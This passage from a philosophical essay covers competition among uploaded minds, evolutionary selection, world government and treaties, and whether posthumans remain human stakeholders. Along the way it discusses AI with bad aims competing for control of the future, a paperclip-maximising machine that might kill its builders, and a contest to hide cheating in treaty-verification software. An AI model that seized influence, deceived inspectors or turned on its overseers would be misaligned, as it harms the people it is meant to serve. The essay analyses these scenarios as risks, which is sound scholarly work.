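These scenarios seem far-fetched partly because the struggle to survive and reproduce is unusually mild today. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Selection continues, though. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian group that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the group has kept growing even though many members leave.

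Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for a long time, partly because couples want few children and partly because each child takes many years to grow up. A copied upload is an adult from the moment it starts running, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. No economy could keep up with that for long. Settling space wouldn't help much, because even at the speed of light, available resources would grow only with about the square of elapsed time, while unrestricted copying would increase the population exponentially. Unless someone limits copying, average income falls until it barely covers the cost of staying alive.

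At that point, even a small taste for leisure is dangerous. Suppose Mira and Nils are uploads with the same skills, and full-time pay has fallen to exactly the cost of the computer each runs on. Nils works all the time. Mira spends a tenth of her time playing the piano, so she earns only 90% of what she needs. She can give up the piano, ask an engineer to remove her wish to play it, or run out of money and stop running. If she owned enough to live on, she could keep playing without matching Nils's hours, at least for as long as the law protected her property.

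Mira's music might remain useful under competition as a way to show ability. Many animals prove their fitness through extravagant displays, as peacocks do with their tails, and people may joke, dance and write poetry partly for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that this would protect such activities. Much natural display serves to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities, much as lenders now check a borrower's bank statements instead of looking for an expensive watch. Some displays also aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, at which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

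### Copies who don't mind dying

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what kind of upload would do best in such a market. An employer could save an upload's state when she was rested and interested in her work, then start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. Researchers could also try different lessons or brain alterations on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the rest.

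An upload who regarded deletion as death would refuse to take part in a market that required it. One who followed Parfit might see deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the previous night, since another copy would carry on with nearly all the same psychological connections. The market would favour uploads who held the second view, whether or not it was true, so even if most uploads sincerely said that deletion was harmless, that would be poor evidence that it was.

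Shulman expects these pressures to produce superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Countries could prohibit them, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon dominate one that doesn't. The country that allows them might also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see those losses as a catastrophe, but to a superorganism they would be like the routine deletion of copies, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had built more computers.

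Competition would also make it hard to be careful. Suppose an alteration makes minds more productive but sometimes causes insanity or changes what they value. Shulman argues that once some groups adopt it, the others may have to adopt it too or fall below subsistence. Lena's month-long trial would then put her at a disadvantage, and so would the safety pacts Bostrom suggests, in which someone gives trusted friends, or an unaltered copy of themselves, the power to reverse any change that person would not have approved beforehand. Both take time, and a rival who skips them gets the benefit of the upgrade sooner.

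The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are less useful and harder to maintain than this suggests. In successful systems in nature and business, the parts tend to share values closely within a small unit, such as a brain or a team, but much less closely within a species or a nation. Parts that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. An employer who kept starting over from one template would lose what the copies had learned, so specialists would outperform its workers at every task. Property, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination, and Hanson thinks they would do so for uploads.

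This is a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would grow until one of them ruled the world, but it's less reassuring about the lives of the copies. Under Hanson's alternative, an upload would agree before it existed to end its life when it could no longer afford to keep living, and he expects some selection for uploads that accept such terms peacefully.

### How fast one type replaces another

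The speed of this process depends mostly on how large an advantage the ruthless have. If they start at 1% of the population, there is one of them for every 99 others. If they also grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, that ratio grows by about 1% a year, and they reach half the population after ln(99) ÷ 0.01 years, or about 460 years. The table gives the times for other advantages.

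| Yearly growth advantage | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 920 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 92 |

A small advantage therefore takes a long time to matter in a human population, and governments would have centuries to notice. They would have much less time with uploads. If uploads copied themselves once a day and the faster type made 1% more copies each time, that type would make up half the population in about 15 months.

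Bostrom distinguishes two ways people who enjoy life for its own sake could be outcompeted. Their rivals could take their resources until they die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and wealth shrinks. For example, if they started as 99% of the population and grew by 1% a year while their rivals grew by 2%, then after 920 years they would be only 1% of the population, even though there would be almost 10,000 times as many of them as at the start.

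Bostrom thinks even this second outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Whether Mira should agree depends on what she wants. A small, secure share is enough if she wants to go on playing the piano with her friends. But if she had hoped that most of the universe would contain something worth caring about, she has lost nearly all of what she hoped for. The second outcome also matters for standing, because Mira could keep all her rights and land yet have almost no influence in a vote that gave each mind an equal say.

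### Why a single power might be necessary

People who foresaw this could try to stop ruthless types from appearing. Error checking would prevent random copying mistakes, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee every effect of learning, enhancing minds and recombining their parts. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Preventing all such changes might require a society that never changed, which he considers undesirable in itself.

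Bostrom would rather change which types succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds that do their own thinking and enjoy their lives. Ruthless types that did useful work without threatening anyone could carry on. Bostrom doubts that private spending would be enough to protect the minds that enjoy their lives. Powerful rivals might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, and their own tastes could change over time. Millions of people might also want such minds to exist in the far future, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

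If one country adopted this policy alone, selection would continue among countries, and those that cared only about output would overtake it. Its leaders might foresee this and abandon the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, since it would have no outside rivals to overtake it if it were inefficient.

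This is less drastic than it sounds, because he counts many arrangements as singletons, including a world government, democratic or not, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. He also considers what would happen if nobody set one up in advance. Different types of agent might fight over resources in shifting alliances, and some of the people who enjoyed life could join the winning side. If technology let allies commit themselves permanently, the winners could guarantee those people's safety. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, and the war would have been a wasteful way to create it.

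### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi divides the possibilities differently and adds one that Bostrom's claim omits. In principle, any of three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future.

The first is a world government that can ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. The largest human groups have grown from bands to cities to states, and a world state could one day form by agreement or conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar surge could take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life.

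The second condition is strong coordination without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing through a system they policed themselves. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that states could secure future treaties by putting large sums in escrow, or by jointly building machines to enforce them. A 2015 programming contest showed how such machines could be rigged. Contestants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked sound to inspectors but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a weapon.

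The third is a strong advantage for defence, which would let people ignore their rivals and live as they liked. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans had similar protection until ships could reach them.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

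To illustrate, suppose that each condition has an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, that chance falls to one in ten.

The inequality holds only if an evolutionary future is certain once all three conditions fail. The estimates also affect one another. Where attack is easy, somebody is more likely to conquer everyone else, so a world that still has no single government may well be one where defence is strong. Assadi argues that people can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident that at least one condition will hold. They don't need to be very confident in any particular one. Giving each condition almost an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed, puts the chance that all three fail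 at about 1%.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Mira may have a way to survive without any of these conditions. She can work as hard as Nils now, save what she earns and play the piano when she is safe. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to humans and AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible so that the humans can decide later how to use it.

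If the assumption holds, having good values is not an inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith compares someone who wants to create happiness with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both would gather resources and defend themselves in the same way, and would differ only in what they did with the resources at the end. Their shares of the future would depend on what each had at the start, rather than on which was more ruthless.

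Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, objected that people often misunderstand their own goals and cannot follow subtle plans, so an AI that deferred to their wishes would repeat mistakes that an AI with its own aims would avoid. Christiano answered that a helpful AI could act on what people would want on reflection, which includes gaining resources and staying in control of them, instead of following every passing instruction. He conceded a different danger, that people may hand their resources to an AI that merely seemed like a good idea at the time.

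Carlsmith lists other ways in which the assumption could fail even if AI did exactly what people wanted:

- Good people may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they would count as a cost in itself.
- They may have to protect fragile biological humans.
- They may spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
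- They may stop to think, and lose ground to someone who doesn't.

Extortion is another example. A group that values many lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to destroy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that better blackmail technology would therefore help reckless and callous groups most.

### Rivals who want the race itself

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two kinds of loss. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Two countries may pile up weapons because each fears the other, or settlers may burn most of a galaxy's resources in a race to claim the next one. Coordination can in principle prevent this, because all sides would prefer to slow down. He is optimistic that better technology will help them agree.

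An agreement to limit competition won't work with a rival that values the competition itself. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. An agent with these values that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. Even the paperclip machine would refuse to do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. People could offer the locust-like agent a treaty that spared both sides the waste, but it would have no reason to sign because it doesn't regard burning galaxies as waste.

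He admits that he gets to choose the rival in this example. It would be surprising if good values could match every conceivable opponent, and real competition might never produce one this extreme. But competition could push people part of the way toward being like that rival. An upload who loves work for its own sake never has to talk herself into it, so she may do slightly better than Mira, who works only so she can play later. Anyone who comes to love growth or power for its own sake could have a similar advantage.

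### What selection might spare

Even a world of locusts might contain some good things. The locusts would probably be highly intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that models itself and the world well enough is conscious. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness without making the mind less capable. This would rule out the final stage of the outsourcing scenario, at least if the winners were single minds of that kind and not loose collections of rented parts.

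He is less hopeful about love. Agents who can help each other may stay pleasant to each other because cooperation is useful, but that usefulness gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. This matters to anyone who reaches parity late or not at all, since they would have little to offer in return.

The AI systems that people would be trying to match raise a similar question. Heylighen thinks people need not fear that AI will want to dominate them, because natural selection produced the human drive for dominance and AI has a different history. He argues that people keep the systems that please them, which makes AI submissive, if anything. That seems right as long as people choose which systems to keep.

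*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when selection would favour AI that helps people. Helping uses up resources, and if it benefits humanity in general, rival AI systems gain as much from it as the helper does. But helping can still benefit an AI system, because systems that share the same software can all break down together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them.

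This protection is fragile in the model. People have to be able to tell which systems helped, and the systems have to need people for repairs. A growing number of AI systems could also spread people's limited help too thinly to matter. Checking which systems helped takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao's results depend on their assumptions and describe AI rather than enhanced humans, but kindness seems more likely to survive in general where others can recognise it and have something to give in return.

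### Whether defence would beat attack

A secure border would let even uncompetitive people live as they pleased. One commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%. By that reckoning, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people tell him such things, and he is right to be wary, since no one has any experience of war in space. A better-founded reason to expect secure borders is that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but Assadi notes that this will take tens of billions of years.

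Strong defence also protects only what people already hold. If everyone can keep whatever they reach first, the fastest settlers take most of the universe, and people who stopped to consider what they wanted get the rest. They might still have a whole galaxy, which is plenty for Mira and her friends. But Assadi points out that defence removes the need for coordination only if people are willing to give things up now for benefits in the distant future, and they might not be.

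The same commenter warned that borders would not stop vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. It may be possible to trigger, in which case an agent with very few resources could wreck the future for everyone unless somebody policed all of space.

### The price of control

Carlsmith believes the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from spreading, but he finds the prospect frightening. Somebody would have to decide which kinds of mind were too dangerous to create, and perhaps limit reproduction, space travel and research. He compares this to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

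Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why such a regime might last. Its leaders would have no outside world to compare themselves with or fall behind, so they could let progress stop, and avoiding all change is an easy rule to follow. Copied minds would give them the means to prevent change. Shulman describes an army and police force of identical copies, each replaced after a short time so that its loyalties never shift, perhaps with one copy assigned to watch each resident. Two countries that distrust each other could use mixed teams of such copies to inspect each other and enforce a treaty, so the same technology could also make a voluntary agreement much easier.

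Someone considering parity may find it hard to tell which danger is worse. Competition might make Mira give up the piano, while a singleton might forbid her to reach parity or permit only enhancements that left her obedient. Bostrom hopes for a minimal singleton that hardly disturbs anyone's life, and Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be a safer aim than world government. Both ideas seem reasonable, but enforcing a treaty strong enough to stop every locust would require many of the powers that make a world government frightening.

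### Whether selection would stop or settle

Technological maturity, when no new inventions remain to upset the existing order, could either strengthen or weaken selection. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that values have kept changing partly because people die, cannot choose what the next generation will care about, and cannot set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and regularly reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Countries could likewise program treaties into their armies' machines. Individuals could also fix their own values, as a zealot might by making himself unable to doubt his religion. If enough powerful people did such things, selection could do little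 to change values.

Assadi expects slower technological change to strengthen selection if competition continues. Many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage survive today, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels. They can last partly because the conditions for success change too fast for any rival practice to take over. The type with a one-point advantage must keep it for 460 years to make up half the population, and the industrial revolution began less than 300 years ago. Once technology matures, an advantage could last indefinitely.

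In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values could become stable. A lasting power might take over the world and prevent any departure from its rules, or decentralised competition in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common. Hanson is more willing than most to accept descendants who have changed a great deal. But people who want their present values to last have a strong reason to reach a secure arrangement before competition can replace those values.

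People may also have to stop competing before competition changes their values. Assadi warns that people who get the chance to stop will choose a future based on the values they have by then. Mira might spend three centuries working as hard as Nils, accept every upgrade she needed to keep up, and finally sign a treaty that made her safe. She could then play the piano for as long as she liked, but she might no longer want to.

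## On what grounds would changed people still count as human stakeholders?

Mira's treaty protects her only as long as the other parties accept that it covers her. After three centuries of upgrades, they could object that they signed it with humans and she is no longer human, or that the woman they dealt with no longer exists. She would then have to argue that she still counts, perhaps because she is still human, still holds the claims she acquired as a human, descends from humanity or shares its values, or matters in her own right whatever she is.

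These reasons don't all cover the same beings. Suppose three beings want a place on the human side of an agreement with AI about how to share out the future. Olga uploaded at forty through a scan that destroyed her brain, and has been enhancing herself for the hundred years since. Petra is a copy that Olga made of herself last week. Quill is an AI whose engineers trained it to hold human values.

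### Being human

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends giving humans special consideration simply because they are human. When people hear that humans are in a burning building, they send help without first asking whether each one is rational or self-aware. Williams thinks it is enough that humans are important to humans. He doesn't claim that they are important to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important.

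Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. They would protect each individual based on whether it has properties such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, being human should count too, because people also value that. If they count because the world is better for containing them, the critics are again assuming a cosmic scale of importance.

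Williams then imagines kindly aliens who have learned to run peaceful societies and want to rid humans, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Humans who resisted would cite loyalty to their species. Williams thinks people rely on this loyalty every day but have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can argue back.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu considers species membership arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't be what they care about. Grau replies that the example only shows that they don't care about the biologist's idea of a species. The everyday idea of a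 human being is older than genetics, and the silicon neighbours would still fit it.

This helps Olga, at least on the day of her scan. But the silicon neighbours had presumably grown up, worked and grown old alongside everyone else, which may be why people would go on thinking of them as human. Olga has no body and has thoughts that no ordinary person could follow. People who shared one kind of life developed the everyday idea of a human being, and it is unclear whether that idea covers her. Petra is in the same position, because copying Olga changed neither what the mind is like nor where it came from. Quill doesn't qualify, however kind it is, for the same reason that Williams's aliens don't.

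Singer replies to Williams that he would side with whoever was doing what is right, though he finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever want to remove humanity. Grau suspects that the two camps have different moral sensibilities and that argument may never resolve their disagreement.

Relying on Williams in a negotiation is also a more practical problem, because once posthumans exist, they can appeal to loyalty too. If humans may favour their own kind, so may Olga, who is posthuman. Williams's argument therefore gives only unenhanced people a reason to stand up for the unenhanced.

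### Being the same claim-holder

Before her scan, Olga owned a flat, had a pension and could vote. She can argue that she should keep these rights because she is the person who acquired them, however much she has changed. In ordinary lives, people can change a great deal and remain the same person in law, which would treat Parfit's Russian nobleman as the same man after he lost his ideals.

This generosity may not extend to uploads. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise natural persons, who count because they are human, and juridical persons, such as companies, which count because the law grants them rights and duties. States have also granted legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and Chesterman thinks most states could grant it to AI systems. He argues that at present none has to and none should, partly because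 companies could use the new legal persons to avoid blame. For example, if a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, even though the car would have no money to pay damages.

A state could use the same power to help Olga. Suppose a court rules that she died in the scanner. If the law let uploads own property, her will could still leave the flat to the upload, just as it could leave it to Petra or Quill. The upload wouldn't have to prove that she is Olga to inherit it. But nobody can leave a vote in a will. To keep Olga's vote, the upload would have to persuade the state that she is the same voter, or that uploads should inherit votes.

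Dearnaley's *Uploading* proposes one vote for each biological person who originally existed. An upload would inherit its original's vote and share it with any other copies, and with the original if they survived the scan. Dearnaley also gives a practical reason to grant uploads rights. People who expected to become second-class citizens as uploads would campaign against that status while they were still alive.

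Dearnaley's rule prevents people from gaining votes by copying themselves. If every mind had a vote in a town of 1,000 voters, Olga could make 1,000 copies of herself and outvote the other 999 people. Under the rule, she and her copies would share one vote.

Dearnaley leaves open how copies should divide a vote. Suppose Olga and Petra each hold half of one, and Petra then makes nine copies of herself. If the state divides the vote equally among all eleven minds, Petra and her copies get ten elevenths of it, and Olga loses most of her share without having done anything. If Petra and her copies have to share Petra's half, each gets a twentieth of the vote and Olga keeps her half. The second method seems fairer, because nobody can gain voting power at a relative's expense by making copies.

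The rule works less well outside politics. Dearnaley would also have copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. A vote can be split, but half a right not to be tortured makes little sense, and it is hard to believe Petra's pain would count for less because Olga exists. The rule also gives nothing to a mind that never had a biological original, such as a digital child Olga might raise, so after a few generations most of the population could have no vote.

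The rule is also more generous than it looks, because Dearnaley would accept a simulation built from statistical data about someone as an upload if it behaved enough like that person. The mind a company built from Dov's diaries might therefore inherit Dov's vote, even though Dov is dead on most accounts of identity. Dearnaley's rule is a way to hand out votes fairly, and a state could adopt it without deciding who has survived.

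Even a full vote might not protect an upload. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay pointed out that whoever runs the computers could power down troublemakers or copy them less often. For her vote to protect her much, Olga would also need control of her own hardware or a law that her hosts couldn't ignore.

Olga has a fairly strong case on this ground if she survived the scan, and Petra has a claim to part of whatever Olga holds. Quill was never a human claim-holder, so it has no claim to inherit unless somebody gives it one.

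### Descent and shared values

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected them to seek their own fortunes while their human parents faded away.

Others have since taken up the idea. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella would welcome only a "worthy successor," which would have to be conscious, among other things. Altman's position is less clear. In his 2017 post about merging with machines, which Torres discusses, he wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He also wrote that without a merger, humans might start digital intelligence and then fade away.

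If descent is enough, all three candidates qualify. Olga and Petra descend from a human mind, and Quill descends from human engineering and probably from a great deal of human writing. But a machine that wanted only paperclips would qualify too, since humans would have built it. Parents usually love their children whatever the children value, but such a machine might kill the people who built it, which children rarely do to their parents.

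Advocates of AI successors tend to add that the successors should have something worth passing on, which raises the question of how much of people's present values has to last. Hanson accepts that competition will change the values of humanity's descendants, as it changed those of humanity's ancestors. He imagines descendants who communicate by text instead of speech and mostly lose interest in music, and he doesn't find this terrible. He argues that nobody insists that future people like today's songs, so those who want to preserve human values have to say how general the values they have in mind are, and why everyone else should choose the same level of generality.

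This is a fair challenge. Mira would be sad to hear that nobody plays the piano in the year 3000, but she might be satisfied if people still made beautiful things for one another. But Hanson also predicts that enough competition will lead descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly. Most people who care about music or friendship would see little of themselves in such a being, even if each change leading to it had been small.

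Sharing people's values makes a being their ally but doesn't give it a stake, just as a guard who cares about children doesn't gain a claim to their inheritance. If shared values were the only test, Quill could have a better claim than Olga, because its engineers tried to give it human values and may have succeeded, while a century of upgrades may have left Olga caring about things no human has ever cared about. Dearnaley describes a perfectly aligned AI as having no selfish desires and wanting to survive only so that it can go on helping. If Quill is like that, it has no reason to ask for a share of its own, and if it does ask, people have some reason to wonder whether its training worked.

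Torres also objects that most people would never get the chance to join the merger that Altman describes. Torres expects technology billionaires to keep the digital afterlife for themselves, and cites their gated communities, bunkers and plans to leave for Mars. Their behavior today is weak evidence about who could afford an upload a century from now. Torres's question about who would own the computers is harder to dismiss, because the owner could decide which minds to run. If only one person in a thousand uploaded, the resulting minds would be the heirs of a small and probably unusual group. The other 999 could reasonably deny that those minds had inherited anything on their behalf.

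Williams's argument also counts against the claim that AI should replace people because that would be better for the universe. If there is no cosmic scale of importance, the superior minds can't rank highly on it. An advocate can reply that they personally prefer a future full of such minds. That preference is coherent, but it is one among eight billion, and people who want their grandchildren to be human don't have to defer to it.

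### Moral status of one's own

A being could also count because of its traits, regardless of its origins. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) imagines scientists altering chimpanzees until they can reason and govern their own lives about as well as adult humans. If these capacities are the basis of what people call human rights, the chimpanzees would have those rights without being human.

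By this standard, Olga counts fully. She can reason and make plans, and if functionalists are right about uploads, she can also suffer. Petra also counts fully, in her own right. Quill can presumably reason, so it would count if reasoning were enough. If consciousness is also necessary, nobody knows whether Quill qualifies.

Moral status is probably the most secure ground for a posthuman's claim, because it doesn't depend on what happened in the scanner or on how the everyday idea of a human being applies to software. Olga's moral status gives everyone a reason not to delete her and to take her interests into account, but it doesn't entitle her to a place among the human parties to the agreement or to the share it sets aside for humans. Similarly, a tourist in France has the same moral status as a French citizen, and the police may not beat either of them, but the tourist can't vote in French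 elections.

### Whether posthumans would count for more

Even if great abilities can give a posthuman full moral status, the philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that greater abilities would not give her a higher one. He treats personhood as a threshold, which a being crosses when it can reason about what to do and hold itself and others to account. Some people do these things far better than others and have no more rights as a result, so he expects enhancement to make people more able without raising their moral status. He allows that a higher status might exist that nobody has yet imagined, but he is not persuaded that one does until someone describes it.

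Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, disagrees. This argument is separate from his case that radical enhancement would cut people off from what they love, because it concerns what posthumans might be entitled to do to everyone else. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A threshold needn't be the last one. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish into the same intermediate class, but there is still an advanced class above it.
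2. People's protection against being sacrificed for others already has limits, so another being could have stronger protection. This point comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If it were permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million, it might still be wrong to kill one posthuman to save the same million.
3. People should expect to be unable to describe a higher status. If it depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, and would already have the status.
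4. There are at least three levels of status so far: rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more. Since reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if no further level lay above persons.
5. Sufficiently enhanced beings would therefore probably conclude that they had a higher status, and people should trust their judgement as a student trusts a better mathematician.

Agar assumes that these beings would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserved, and this worries him. People feed carrots to rabbits and run painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Posthumans with a higher status might be entitled to experiment on humans, who would make excellent subjects because the two are closely related. He doubts that humans would share in the benefits, since no hospital puts a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. He concludes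 that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings. Nobody has a duty to create them, and if they never exist, they have no needs that outrank anyone else's.

The inference from three levels of moral status to a fourth is weak. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because a person can reason about rights and duties. Each level adds a new kind of ability, and it isn't clear that reasoning much better would be a new kind. Agar could answer that ordinary people wouldn't recognise the new kind. But then they couldn't check whether anyone had it, and those who claimed it would benefit from being believed. Students can trust a mathematician about a theorem partly because the mathematician doesn't gain at their expense if it is true.

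A higher status for posthumans might not lower anyone else's protection. Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person merely to benefit others. One is that persons can reason about what to do, which would remain true whoever else came along. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would stop being true if posthumans outranked them. He prefers the second because every known gap in status seems to permit sacrifice. But the lower-status beings in his examples, such as carrots and monkeys, also lack the kind of reasoning that makes someone a person, so the examples fit either explanation. Williams makes a similar point about Robert Nozick's argument that people who eat less intelligent animals would have to let sufficiently clever aliens eat them. A meat-eater's reason for eating chickens may be how little they understand, rather than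 how much less they understand than the meat-eater does.

Other philosophers have taken positions between Buchanan's and Agar's, or outside that range. Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that Buchanan fails to answer the worry that higher-status beings would harm everyone else, but offers another response to it. He also suggested to Agar that if the difference in status were small, it might matter only in extreme emergencies. Savulescu treats moral status as a matter of degree and, according to Grau, accepts that more intelligent people have more of a right to live. Brennan mentions J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement might lower a being's moral status.

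The parties to an agreement don't have to settle this, because they could adopt Buchanan's threshold as a rule and give the same basic protection to everyone who can reason about rights and duties. Unenhanced people would want such a rule, but Olga has a selfish reason to want it too. If she claims to outrank ordinary people because she is more intelligent than they are, any AI that is more intelligent than Olga can make the same claim against her.

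### People who do not change

Some people will probably remain unenhanced even if enhancement is safe and affordable. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a decent liberal state that offers everyone beneficial genetic enhancements without forcing anyone to accept them. Many people refuse because they distrust the government and the large companies involved, believe that changing human genes would take away human dignity, or find the science too complicated. Bognar compares them to people who refused COVID-19 vaccines. Over time, the country could divide into enhanced and unenhanced classes without anyone having planned it.

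The unenhanced would still have grounds for complaint even if they had chosen their position, just as people who refuse vaccines keep their votes. And many of them would have had no choice, because their parents decided for them before they were born.

People who are not enhanced might still lose some of their freedom. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental abilities. Societies already restrict the liberties of adults with severe cognitive impairments, for example by keeping them from voting or managing their own money, and usually claim that this is for those adults' own good. Wikler imagines a large enhanced population whose members are as far above ordinary people as ordinary people are above those adults. He tentatively suggests that, in at least some circumstances, the enhanced might have a duty to treat everyone else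 in the same protective way.

Much depends on how competence is defined. If it is relative to other people, ordinary people would become incompetent once enough others were enhanced. They would remain competent if it means being able to run one's own life, and a classical liberal could insist that a neighbour's greater intelligence gives the neighbour no right to manage anyone else's affairs. The liberal answer is more convincing, because economists would make better financial decisions than most adults, yet few people think economists should therefore control everyone's bank accounts.

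But people whose minds haven't changed can still lose the ability to run their own lives if life becomes too complicated. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether greatly enhanced beings would be entitled to set up political arrangements too complex for ordinary people to take part in, just as adults run institutions that children can't follow. Suppose Rosa, who has never enhanced herself, can manage her own tenancy under a ten-page lease. If posthuman landlords switch to million-page leases, she no longer can. A court that then appointed a guardian for her would be responding to a problem the landlords had created. To avoid this, an agreement could require that unenhanced people always have access to homes, courts and elections they can understand, even if posthumans use more elaborate ones among themselves.

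Chesterman wonders whether humans will one day have to ask AI for recognition instead of deciding whether to grant it. Rosa could have to ask posthumans for recognition too. Although she would be indisputably human and the same person she had always been, she would still depend on others to treat her as a stakeholder.

### Who would speak for the unenhanced

Rosa might want Olga to negotiate for her because Olga was once an ordinary woman and can follow AI proposals that Rosa could never evaluate. An unenhanced negotiator would approve plans based on a summary, as Gita does.

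Olga now wants things for herself, which is a problem. Suppose an agreement divides a supply of energy between AI systems and a human side made up of 8 billion unenhanced people and 2 billion posthumans. Each posthuman uses a thousand times as much energy as an unenhanced person. The AI side makes two offers.

| Offer to the human side | Unenhanced people receive | Posthumans receive |
|---|---|---|
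| 40% of the energy, in equal shares per person | 32% | 8% |
| 60% of the energy, in proportion to use | 0.24% | 59.76% |

Posthuman negotiators would do far better with the second offer, and they could truthfully say they had won a larger share for humanity. They could accept it without being wicked. Olga could sincerely believe that a mind a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as much, and she might have an argument for this that Rosa couldn't answer.

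Posthumans might also share more principles with the AI systems than with Rosa. Williams expected some humans to collaborate with the kindly aliens he imagined, on the basis of principles both sides accepted. He ended by asking his readers which side they were on, and Olga may not have a clear answer.

It would be safer to treat posthumans as a third party with interests of its own, and to give unenhanced people seats that only they can fill and a veto over changes to their basic protections. Williams points out that humans will always have to act as trustees for other animals, which can't ask for justifications or understand them, whereas oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves. Unenhanced people can speak for themselves, even if they need help with the details, and would be unwise to give that up.

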